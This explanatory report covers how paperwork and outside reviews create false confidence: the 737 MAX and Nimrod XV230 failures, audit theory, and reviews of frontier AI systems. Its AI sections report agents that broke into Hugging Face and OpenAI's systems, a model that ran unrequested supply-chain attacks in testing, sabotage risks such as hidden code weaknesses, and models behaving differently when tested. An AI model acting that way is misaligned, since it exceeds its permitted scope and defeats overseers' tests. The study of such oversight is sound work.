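A signed record of which model is running protects a hospital only if it stays accurate and somebody there reads it. Both conditions have failed in aviation, where authorities have long approved aircraft largely from documents that manufacturers write. Official investigators have examined two of the resulting disasters. Key documents for the Boeing 737 MAX described an earlier version of one of its functions. Those for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, listed many unresolved hazards, and the independent adviser approved the documents without reading them.

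### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that software called MCAS had pushed the noses of both aircraft down. The software had relied on a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft were stalling (losing lift because their noses were too high).

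The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. After the second crash, it asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. This group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX might otherwise have broken the rules on handling in tight turns at high speed. The software moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the control column would feel right to the pilot. Test flights then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. At low speed the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the limit on each movement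 had grown from 0.6 degrees in the original safety analysis to 2.5 degrees. In its covering letter, JATR described MCAS as changing from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on an assumption about pilots. If MCAS acted when it shouldn't, a pilot would notice within one second and react within three more. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so before the pilot stopped it, it would travel

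0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing considered manageable. At the same speed, a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes about nine seconds. MCAS could also reset and give the command again. The FAA (2022) later listed these repeated commands as a safety issue, along with the single sensor and the amount of movement that MCAS could order.

JATR found no studies that supported the four-second figure. It came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the event. The crews of the two lost aircraft also didn't react as Boeing had assumed.

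The assessment's arithmetic was also doubtful. It classed one MCAS fault as "hazardous", one grade below catastrophic, so the probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing met that limit partly by including a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying within the relevant range of speeds and manoeuvres. The fault itself could then be as likely as one in ten thousand. In JATR's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for showing that a system was safe.

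### Who knew that MCAS had changed

Boeing never updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. Some FAA staff heard about the function, but the information was scattered across several documents and reached groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, and received it too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

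The FAA also let a unit inside Boeing approve parts of the company's work on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate like this, and JATR doesn't think that delegation by itself compromises safety. The FAA at first kept the job of checking the safety documents for MCAS, but later handed that to the Boeing unit too. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

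A separate FAA board assessed what training pilots would need. During certification, information about MCAS was removed from Boeing's draft operating manual for crews. The board therefore didn't fully understand MCAS and couldn't properly judge the training, and pilots couldn't learn about MCAS from the manual.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report and that Republicans on the committee called it partisan.

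Some of what Boeing told the FAA was false or had no good support, such as the four-second assumption. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. (Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.)

The original description of MCAS was true of the function that Boeing first designed, so checking it against that design would have revealed nothing wrong. JATR's informed judgment, made in hindsight, is that if the FAA's technical staff had known how the final version of MCAS worked, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's main control over the nose.

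Besides the missing pages in the manual, JATR found a subtler omission in the data sheet that sets out which regulations an aircraft meets. The sheet listed exceptions for about 40 regulations but none for the rule on whether crews can safely use their equipment, so a reader would conclude that the whole aircraft complied with it. Boeing had applied the rule only to part of the aircraft and had never assessed MCAS against it. Readers would have been making the closed-world assumption, and the number of listed exceptions would have made the list look complete.

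The approval process also had a gap. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA examines the changes and whatever they affect. MCAS relied on the sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air, but that sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect it. Reviewers could therefore miss the connection while following the rule for modified aircraft, and JATR concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed it.

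### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's report for the British government, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturers had created this danger in three stages by fitting one hot duct in about 1969, adding another in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

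The Nimrod's safety case should have caught the problem. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the company then responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

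The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened next. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot ducts. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which hadn't read them carefully, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

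In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place at a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. They might have known about the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s, which had come to seem normal. In November 2004 a hot duct burst on another Nimrod. According to the review, this was a warning that those responsible should have acted on.

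The "Tolerable" rating was false, and so was the impression that BAE Systems had finished its work. But the most damaging belief was probably an outdated one, held by almost everyone involved, that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Its makers had modified it during those years, and the air force had used it more heavily since the late 1990s. Haddon-Cave complains more generally that safety cases for old military aircraft described them as they were originally designed and ignored their age. The Nimrod safety case also failed to address a crucial gap, the lack of any system for putting out a fire in the compartment that held the ducts.

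BAE Systems did, however, include H73 in its work and mark it as unfinished. Like an empty field on a model card, that mark could help only if someone read it and had the authority to wait for an answer.

BAE Systems accepted responsibility for its failings and apologised in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*). Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming from the start that the system was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

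### How paperwork creates confidence

The engineers who left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards open had recorded many doubts, but the people who received their work signed it off. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce knowledge about a technology know its weak points and are fairly uncertain about it. People who are committed to the technology but only use the results are much surer, and outsiders who oppose it are the least sure. MacKenzie drew uncertainty across these groups as a curve with a dip in the middle, which he called the *certainty trough*.

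He based the curve on interviews and documents about missiles, and sketched it rather than plotting it from measurements. It doesn't hold everywhere. Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of climate scientists, found that people who build models can also be overconfident about them. The Nimrod's ground crews don't fit neatly either, because they used the aircraft but knew a great deal about its faults. A hospital board that wants a triage assistant but has never seen it tested would be much closer to the bottom of the trough.

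In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting, doubted that auditors would correct this overconfidence. He argued that they increasingly check an organisation's records and control systems instead of its work, partly because records are easier to check. Organisations then learn to produce good records, and the audit reassures people although nobody has examined the work. Power was interpreting how auditing spread through British finance, hospitals and universities, and he didn't measure how often audits fail.

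A former railway inspector gave more direct testimony to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. The inspector, whom Haddon-Cave quotes, said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, criticized the aim of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will be subject to confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and giving too little weight to other evidence. She would prefer analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe. She cites psychological research on the bias and accidents such as the Nimrod's, but no trial in which some analysts argued for a system's safety and others against it.

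Haddon-Cave makes the same criticism of the diagrams in many safety cases. The top box claims that the equipment is safe, and everything below it has to support that claim. But confirmation bias only partly explains the Nimrod failure, because BAE Systems' analysts recorded hazard H73 and left it open. The bias seems to have mattered more afterwards, among people who wanted the task finished and already believed the aircraft was safe.

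Whatever the motive, the handover meetings could hardly have uncovered the fire risk, because the adviser hadn't read about it. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term *probative blindness* for safety work that makes people more confident although it couldn't have revealed a problem. By the law of likelihood, if QinetiQ would have signed whether or not the ducts were dangerous, its signature was no evidence of safety.

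Rae and Alexander developed the idea from accounts of past accidents. Those accounts provide examples, but they are a poor guide to how common empty safety checks are, because nobody investigates the ones on machines that never crash. A board can still use the idea before anything goes wrong. Before each check, the hospital could ask which result would make it refuse the triage assistant. If no possible result would, it can skip the check.

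### Why airliners are safe anyway

Commercial aviation is the obvious counterexample, because authorities approve airliners largely from documents and airliners are very safe. JATR's covering letter gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the five years to 2019. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in more than ten years. Authorities had approved most of the airliners flying in those years on much the same paperwork as the 737 MAX.

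Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test for that, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that manufacturers can credibly claim such reliability because they change their designs slowly, not because of the paperwork. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for many millions of hours, investigators have studied nearly every crash, and engineers have fixed the problems they found. On Downer's account, manufacturers use the documents mostly to apply this experience to the next aircraft.

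Downer uses historical and sociological evidence to study how regulators and manufacturers really work, and he contrasts airliners with machines such as nuclear reactors, which are too few to supply the same experience. His evidence can't prove that stable designs cause airliners' safety record, because airlines also have well-trained crews and strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. But that explanation fits the 737 MAX quite well. JATR found that MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had never anticipated, so the long record of earlier 737s provided little evidence about it.

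Experience protects people only if it comes from the same machine doing the same job, and if someone investigates the near misses. The Nimrod's 30-year record misled people, but the aircraft had its refuelling equipment for only part of that time, and nobody took the early fuel leaks as a warning. The record therefore doesn't count against Downer, though it seems to at first.

AI systems meet few of these conditions. Developers may replace a language model within months, and engineers can't inspect what changed in the new weights as they could with a redesigned valve. The triage assistant's patients also differ from one hospital to the next, while the physics of flight is much the same everywhere. Its failures can be harder to notice than a plane crash, because hospital staff may never trace a patient's decline to the assistant. Makers of medical devices generally have to report serious injuries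 to regulators, but someone first has to connect the injury with the device.

AI has an advantage in other respects. A widely used model builds up experience far faster than an aircraft does, and software can log every case. Most single errors are also much less harmful than a crash, so a hospital doesn't need odds of one in a billion and can learn something useful from a fairly short record. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 visits and doctors who check every one find no missed emergencies. The hospital can then be 95% confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 50,000 visits a year, that still allows for up to 15 missed emergencies. The figure applies only to that version of the assistant and to patients like those it has seen, so the count starts again when the vendor changes the model.

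Some parts of the assistant, such as the software that opens patient records, may satisfy Downer's conditions because they have run unchanged in many hospitals for years. The hospital could reasonably trust those parts in their old use. But the 737's angle sensor was also unchanged, and it became far more dangerous once new software began to move the tail based on its readings.

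## How much do outside reviewers of AI systems see?

The developer of an AI system often decides what outside reviewers may look at. This differs from the Nimrod case, in which the independent adviser didn't read documents it was supposed to be checking. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found that outside audits of the leading systems had mostly relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send a system inputs and see its outputs. They argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

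### What each kind of access allows

A developer can give a reviewer several kinds of access, alone or together.

| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | Some of the failures that customers could meet | Whether there are others, and which part caused a failure |
| Queries with the safeguards off | What the model might do if a filter failed | How often customers would see that behaviour |
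| Internal documents and data | What the developer tested, and where a problem came from | Whether the running system matches the documents |
| The weights | Hidden abilities, and failures that are hard to find by typing questions | How customers will use the model |
| Interviews with staff | How the developer produced its records and figures | Whatever the staff don't know or won't tell |

A reviewer who can only send queries to a system can prove that a failure exists, but can't rule it out with any finite number of queries. Suppose one input in 100,000 triggers a fault. A reviewer who sends 10,000 random queries has a 90% chance of missing it, while customers who send a million queries a month will trigger it about ten times. In practice, reviewers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, which improves their chances but makes the result depend on how well they guess. They also can't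 use queries alone to study a filter separately from the model behind it.

With the weights, a reviewer can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Reviewers can also train the model a little further. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of new examples restored those abilities. They also describe how a reviewer could study a model's internal workings to check whether it flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. Queries can only supply examples of answers that did or didn't seem slanted. Finding no sign in the model's internal state of whether the user was conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers, though the methods for checking this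 are imperfect.

Internal documents also help reviewers, who can see what the developer has already tested and test something else. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Model cards provide some internal information too, but Casper and colleagues consider them much less informative than full records of training and testing.

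*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries. It argues that they are the minimum for an informative audit because they give concrete evidence about the system under review, and that they carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the other paper, which is about what an audit should add to that minimum. For the hospital, queries may well be the most useful kind of access, because the weights alone wouldn't show how the installed assistant handles the hospital's own patients.

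Developers worry that reviewers with deeper access could leak a model or its secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that reviewers can work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the weights. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, so they had a professional interest in better access.

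### Documents and answers

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two earlier models, and in May METR (2026) published a review of one section of a later report. The review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes especially clearly what the reviewers saw. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

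According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages cut from the public version. Anthropic also shared a draft of its own internal critique and answered more than two dozen questions. All the non-public evidence METR lists therefore consisted of documents and answers to questions. METR also drew on its own tests of the model, which it hadn't run for this review.

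The answers gave METR information that was missing from the report, and they changed its opinion in both directions. Anthropic explained why the model had become less likely to refuse safety research tasks, and METR dropped an objection. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, though staff had then looked at those themselves. It also admitted that its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a second task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the other experiments.

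One of METR's better criticisms needed no special access. Anthropic's case that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could, even with three months of improvements to its tools. The public system card showed that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

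METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad intentions from the company's tests, mainly because models can behave differently when they detect a test. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and no document could have supplied that evidence before release.

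Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. METR reworded one minor point and says that nothing important to its major conclusions was lost. A veto matters even when nobody uses it, because readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants developers to give up the general veto in future and keep only the right to redact.

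### Six days at OpenAI

The Opus 4.6 reviewers mostly judged an argument that Anthropic had written, but METR received raw records in its next major assignment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

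METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the evidence in enough detail that readers can sort it by how the investigators obtained it.

| How they came by it | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Examined it themselves | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
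| Could not examine it | The main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated; OpenAI's data systems, except for the datasets it handed over; OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Relied on OpenAI's word | That the transcripts were unredacted, and that the main model was a research model not intended for production |

The investigators noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but that is weaker than having copied the records themselves.

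OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigation didn't cover related incidents in training since May or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also didn't assess how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The lack of failed safeguards in the report is therefore not evidence that none failed. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover causes too, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

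During the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This search could miss agents whose involvement looked different. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

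To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. From this, METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, although many transcripts lacked small parts. Reviewers can seldom estimate how much they are missing, and a hospital board that has only a vendor's card can't. The investigators could because the messages were a second record of the same events.

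OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR could tell readers if OpenAI had made an important redaction that the text didn't describe, and it said this hadn't happened. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure is useful to readers because reviewers who depend on invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

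### What "externally tested" means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI ran the test entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off.

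Like OpenAI's own figure for Sol without safeguards, the 29.2% doesn't describe the product customers get. It is better evidence of how much depends on the filters. A tester with access only to the finished product might have seen the filters block the attack and never learned that the model would attempt it.

If a developer states in a system card only that outsiders tested the model, readers can't tell whether the testers had raw records and interviews, a version without safeguards, or an afternoon of typing questions. The statement is very weak evidence of safety, since the developer can truthfully make it whatever the testers found. Readers need to know which version the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, who chose the questions, who could stop publication, and what the results were. Even then, the hospital would know only about the language model, not about the triage assistant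 built on it.

### Pledges and laws

Outside reviewers may soon have more regular access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to the idea, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match it. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor but cannot be enforced in court. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028.

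An embedded evaluator could keep investigating a question as new ones arose, whereas METR had to wait for OpenAI to invite it back. But the pledges will add little if developers can still decide which records evaluators see and what they may publish. Casper and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it, and most of these pledges are voluntary. They also come from the companies that build the largest models, so they wouldn't require the triage vendor to give evaluators access.

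### Language models as reviewers

Reviewers who get more access can end up with more material than they can read. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators handed most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also used by about 5% of the agents under investigation. The assistants produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The assistants also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no case of an assistant lying, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

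A hospital board might also ask a language model to read its vendor's 200-page report. The model would probably be good at finding a statement about children if the report contained one, but it might not detect that such a statement was missing.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and sets of code changes. They then gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list the missing lines. An ordinary program can do this easily by comparing the two texts.

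The F1 score they used combines precision *P*, the share of listed lines that really were missing, with recall *R*, the share of missing lines that the model listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model that lists half of the missing lines and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores about 67%. The table shows four of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
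|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting original ones, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. When lines were deleted, models surprisingly did worse if fewer were missing.

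The researchers propose that language models miss deletions because they attend to the relevant pieces of their input, and a deletion leaves no piece to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without extra reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also makes the task easier in other ways. It suggests that an empty field in a model card would help a machine reader notice that information is missing.

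These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do much better. The scores for code changes also depend heavily on the test setup. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with two automatically written versions of the test program and got 23.36 and 44.65. The first score was lower mainly because that version led to far more wrongly listed lines.

More recent studies of harder tasks have found the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Companies often use a second language model to check such notes against the transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and counted how often a checking model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, the checkers were right in 79 to 94% of pairs when the error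 added or altered information, but in only 50 to 63% when it left information out. Guessing would be right in half of the pairs. Rewording the instructions or having the model vote several times didn't make the checkers usable.

Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. If half of all notes omit something important, a note that this checker passes still has a 0.631/(0.631 + 0.938), or 40%, chance of having such an omission. The lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems and may benefit from better checkers, though the results are not favorable to the product.

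*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap in a task about word meanings. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, had to correct lists of acceptable answers. They caught 71 to 86% of the wrong answers that researchers had added, but recovered only 10 to 37.5% of the correct ones that researchers had removed. The largest model recovered the most, but it also proposed an average of more than five additions to each already complete list.

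Language models and people may overlook omissions for different reasons. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as plain errors, presumably because they knew what such a note ought to contain. The checking models did badly even though they had the full transcript to compare with the note. A model reading the vendor's card would have no transcript and would need some other way of knowing that the test should have included children.

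## What helps readers notice what a description leaves out?

A hospital board is more likely to notice that an AI system's model card leaves out children if it lists what the card should contain before reading it. Researchers have tested several ways of prompting people to think about missing information, but not with AI documents. Organisations also use tools such as lists of exclusions and vendor questionnaires, mostly without checking whether they help readers notice omissions. Some newer ideas are still only proposals.

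### Asking people what is missing

In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo repeated the fault-tree experiment with managers in the hospitality industry. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes listed in one branch of a diagram, according to *Managing Overconfidence*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that Russo co-wrote. Like the students before them, the managers moved very little of the missing causes' probability to "all other". Their estimates improved when they came up with more causes themselves. They apparently knew more than they had used, like the participants who needed only Enke's reminder about hidden numbers.

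Before opening the vendor's card, each member of a safety board could write down which patients and faults it should cover. Members who know emergency medicine may well write the best lists. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less misled by missing branches, but even they didn't fully allow for them.

Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) studied a more general prompt in *Known Unknowns*. They first asked 134 students trivia questions with two possible answers and had them estimate their chance of being right. For three of the questions, students also listed reasons for feeling more or less confident, and later rated each reason from 1 (about something known) to 7 (about something unknown). On those questions, their average confidence was 67.4%, and they were correct 62.2% of the time. Overconfidence was about 3.8 percentage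 points lower for each point closer to the "unknown" end of the scale.

That could just mean that unsure people mention unknowns more often. In two further experiments, the researchers therefore had some participants list what they didn't know before rating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than a standard technique of listing reasons why another answer might be right. It also lowered confidence only on topics where people had been overconfident, which would make it much more useful to a board than a prompt that raised doubt about everything equally.

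Walters and colleagues expected the prompt to reduce misplaced confidence without changing people's answers. Lower confidence might be enough for a board to postpone an approval, but someone would still have to find out how the assistant performs with children. The study also used trivia questions, which are very different from a vendor's report.

Naming a possibility can make it seem much more likely. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large international accounting firms judged how likely various events were at a client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that together meant the same thing more than doubled its perceived likelihood. This doesn't show that the higher estimate was better. A checklist that divides "children" into four age bands might make the board overestimate the danger.

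Thinking concretely also seems to help. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that people thinking concretely were more sensitive to missing information, and made more moderate judgments, than people thinking abstractly. The chair of the board might ask members to imagine what would happen to one feverish two-year-old in the department on a night when the medical model is down, although this goes beyond what the experiment tested.

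Prompting readers to look for missing information probably helps more than a lecture on omission neglect. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, writing about business, report that in their experience awareness of biases has done little to improve decisions. Prompts, however, require somebody to alert the reader, as *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* points out. A hospital could make the prompt a fixed agenda item so that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering.

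### Remedies already in use

The simplest remedy is for the author to state what a document doesn't cover, as METR did when it listed the questions its investigation at OpenAI had left out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want model cards to include a "scope" section, which would mark as out of scope any known issues that the producer can't or doesn't intend to resolve. A deployer would want to know about those issues, but a card also needs to state which conditions nobody has examined.

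Stated exclusions don't help readers when they are as broad as "not intended for production". If a description says "not tested on patients under sixteen", a hospital board can count how many of its own patients that covers.

Reporting standards list the facts that authors should include. Medicine has the longest experience with them. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, dates from 1996. Reviews have found that articles in journals that endorse it tend to be more complete but still often omit required items. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a similar standard for reports on tests of dangerous AI abilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. It covers how a test relates to the feared harm, how the developer built and scored it, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how the results affected the developer's conclusions.

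STREAM is voluntary and was never meant for products like the triage assistant. More generally, standards of this kind can make the report of a test complete without revealing that nobody ran some other test. A vendor could describe its trial on 4,000 adults in full detail without having to mention children.

In a procurement questionnaire, the buyer chooses the topics. The GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet asks every vendor the same questions, so readers can see when an answer is missing. But the questions are open-ended, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that vendors often answer them without giving any performance results. Narrower questions would be harder to evade. A vendor can answer "How accurate is the system?" with "highly accurate", but "How many of the test patients were under sixteen?" requires a number, which may be zero.

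A deployer can also test the system on its own cases, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. A small sample can reveal a large gap. Suppose the hospital picks 100 past visits at random and 25 of them are by children. If the assistant agrees with the senior nurse about 15 of the 25, the true rate of agreement for children is probably between 41% and 77%. That range is too wide for setting policy, but it is enough to show that the vendor's 92% doesn't apply to children. With 100 children and the same rate of agreement, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

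A random sample is a poor way to find problems in rare situations. The general model would assess children in only two or three of the 100 visits, so the hospital would have to switch off the specialised model and rerun the children's cases. It would do so only if it knew there were two models. A small hospital may also have nobody to run the trial, and an update can make the results obsolete. Disclosing updates whose effects exceed a threshold would at least tell the hospital when to repeat the trial.

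### Starting from the hospital instead of the card

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, a document that changes along with the system. It would keep a running record of fixed flaws and give each safety hazard an identifier, much as the software industry numbers security flaws. A hospital could then check whether its version included a particular repair. However, the record would include only flaws that somebody had found, reported and fixed, so a new product's record might be empty because the product is safe or because hardly anyone has used it.

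*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) starts from the setting where a system will be deployed. In context specification, people who will choose, use, answer for or be affected by the system first explain what matters to them, for example in interviews or workshops. A team then turns these concerns into defined, observable properties. The resulting Context Brief describes the people involved, their decision points, their constraints and the ways the system could affect outcomes. It also lists what remains uncertain, and whether a computer test could settle each question or someone has to observe the system in use.

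Their example is a rail company that wants software to rank applicants for jobs as operations controllers. One concern is that staff may rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills. The brief explains that this could happen if people short of time trust the top-ranked candidates by default. It also lists missing evidence, such as how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides. No vendor could have put these facts in a card, because they concern the rail company's own staff.

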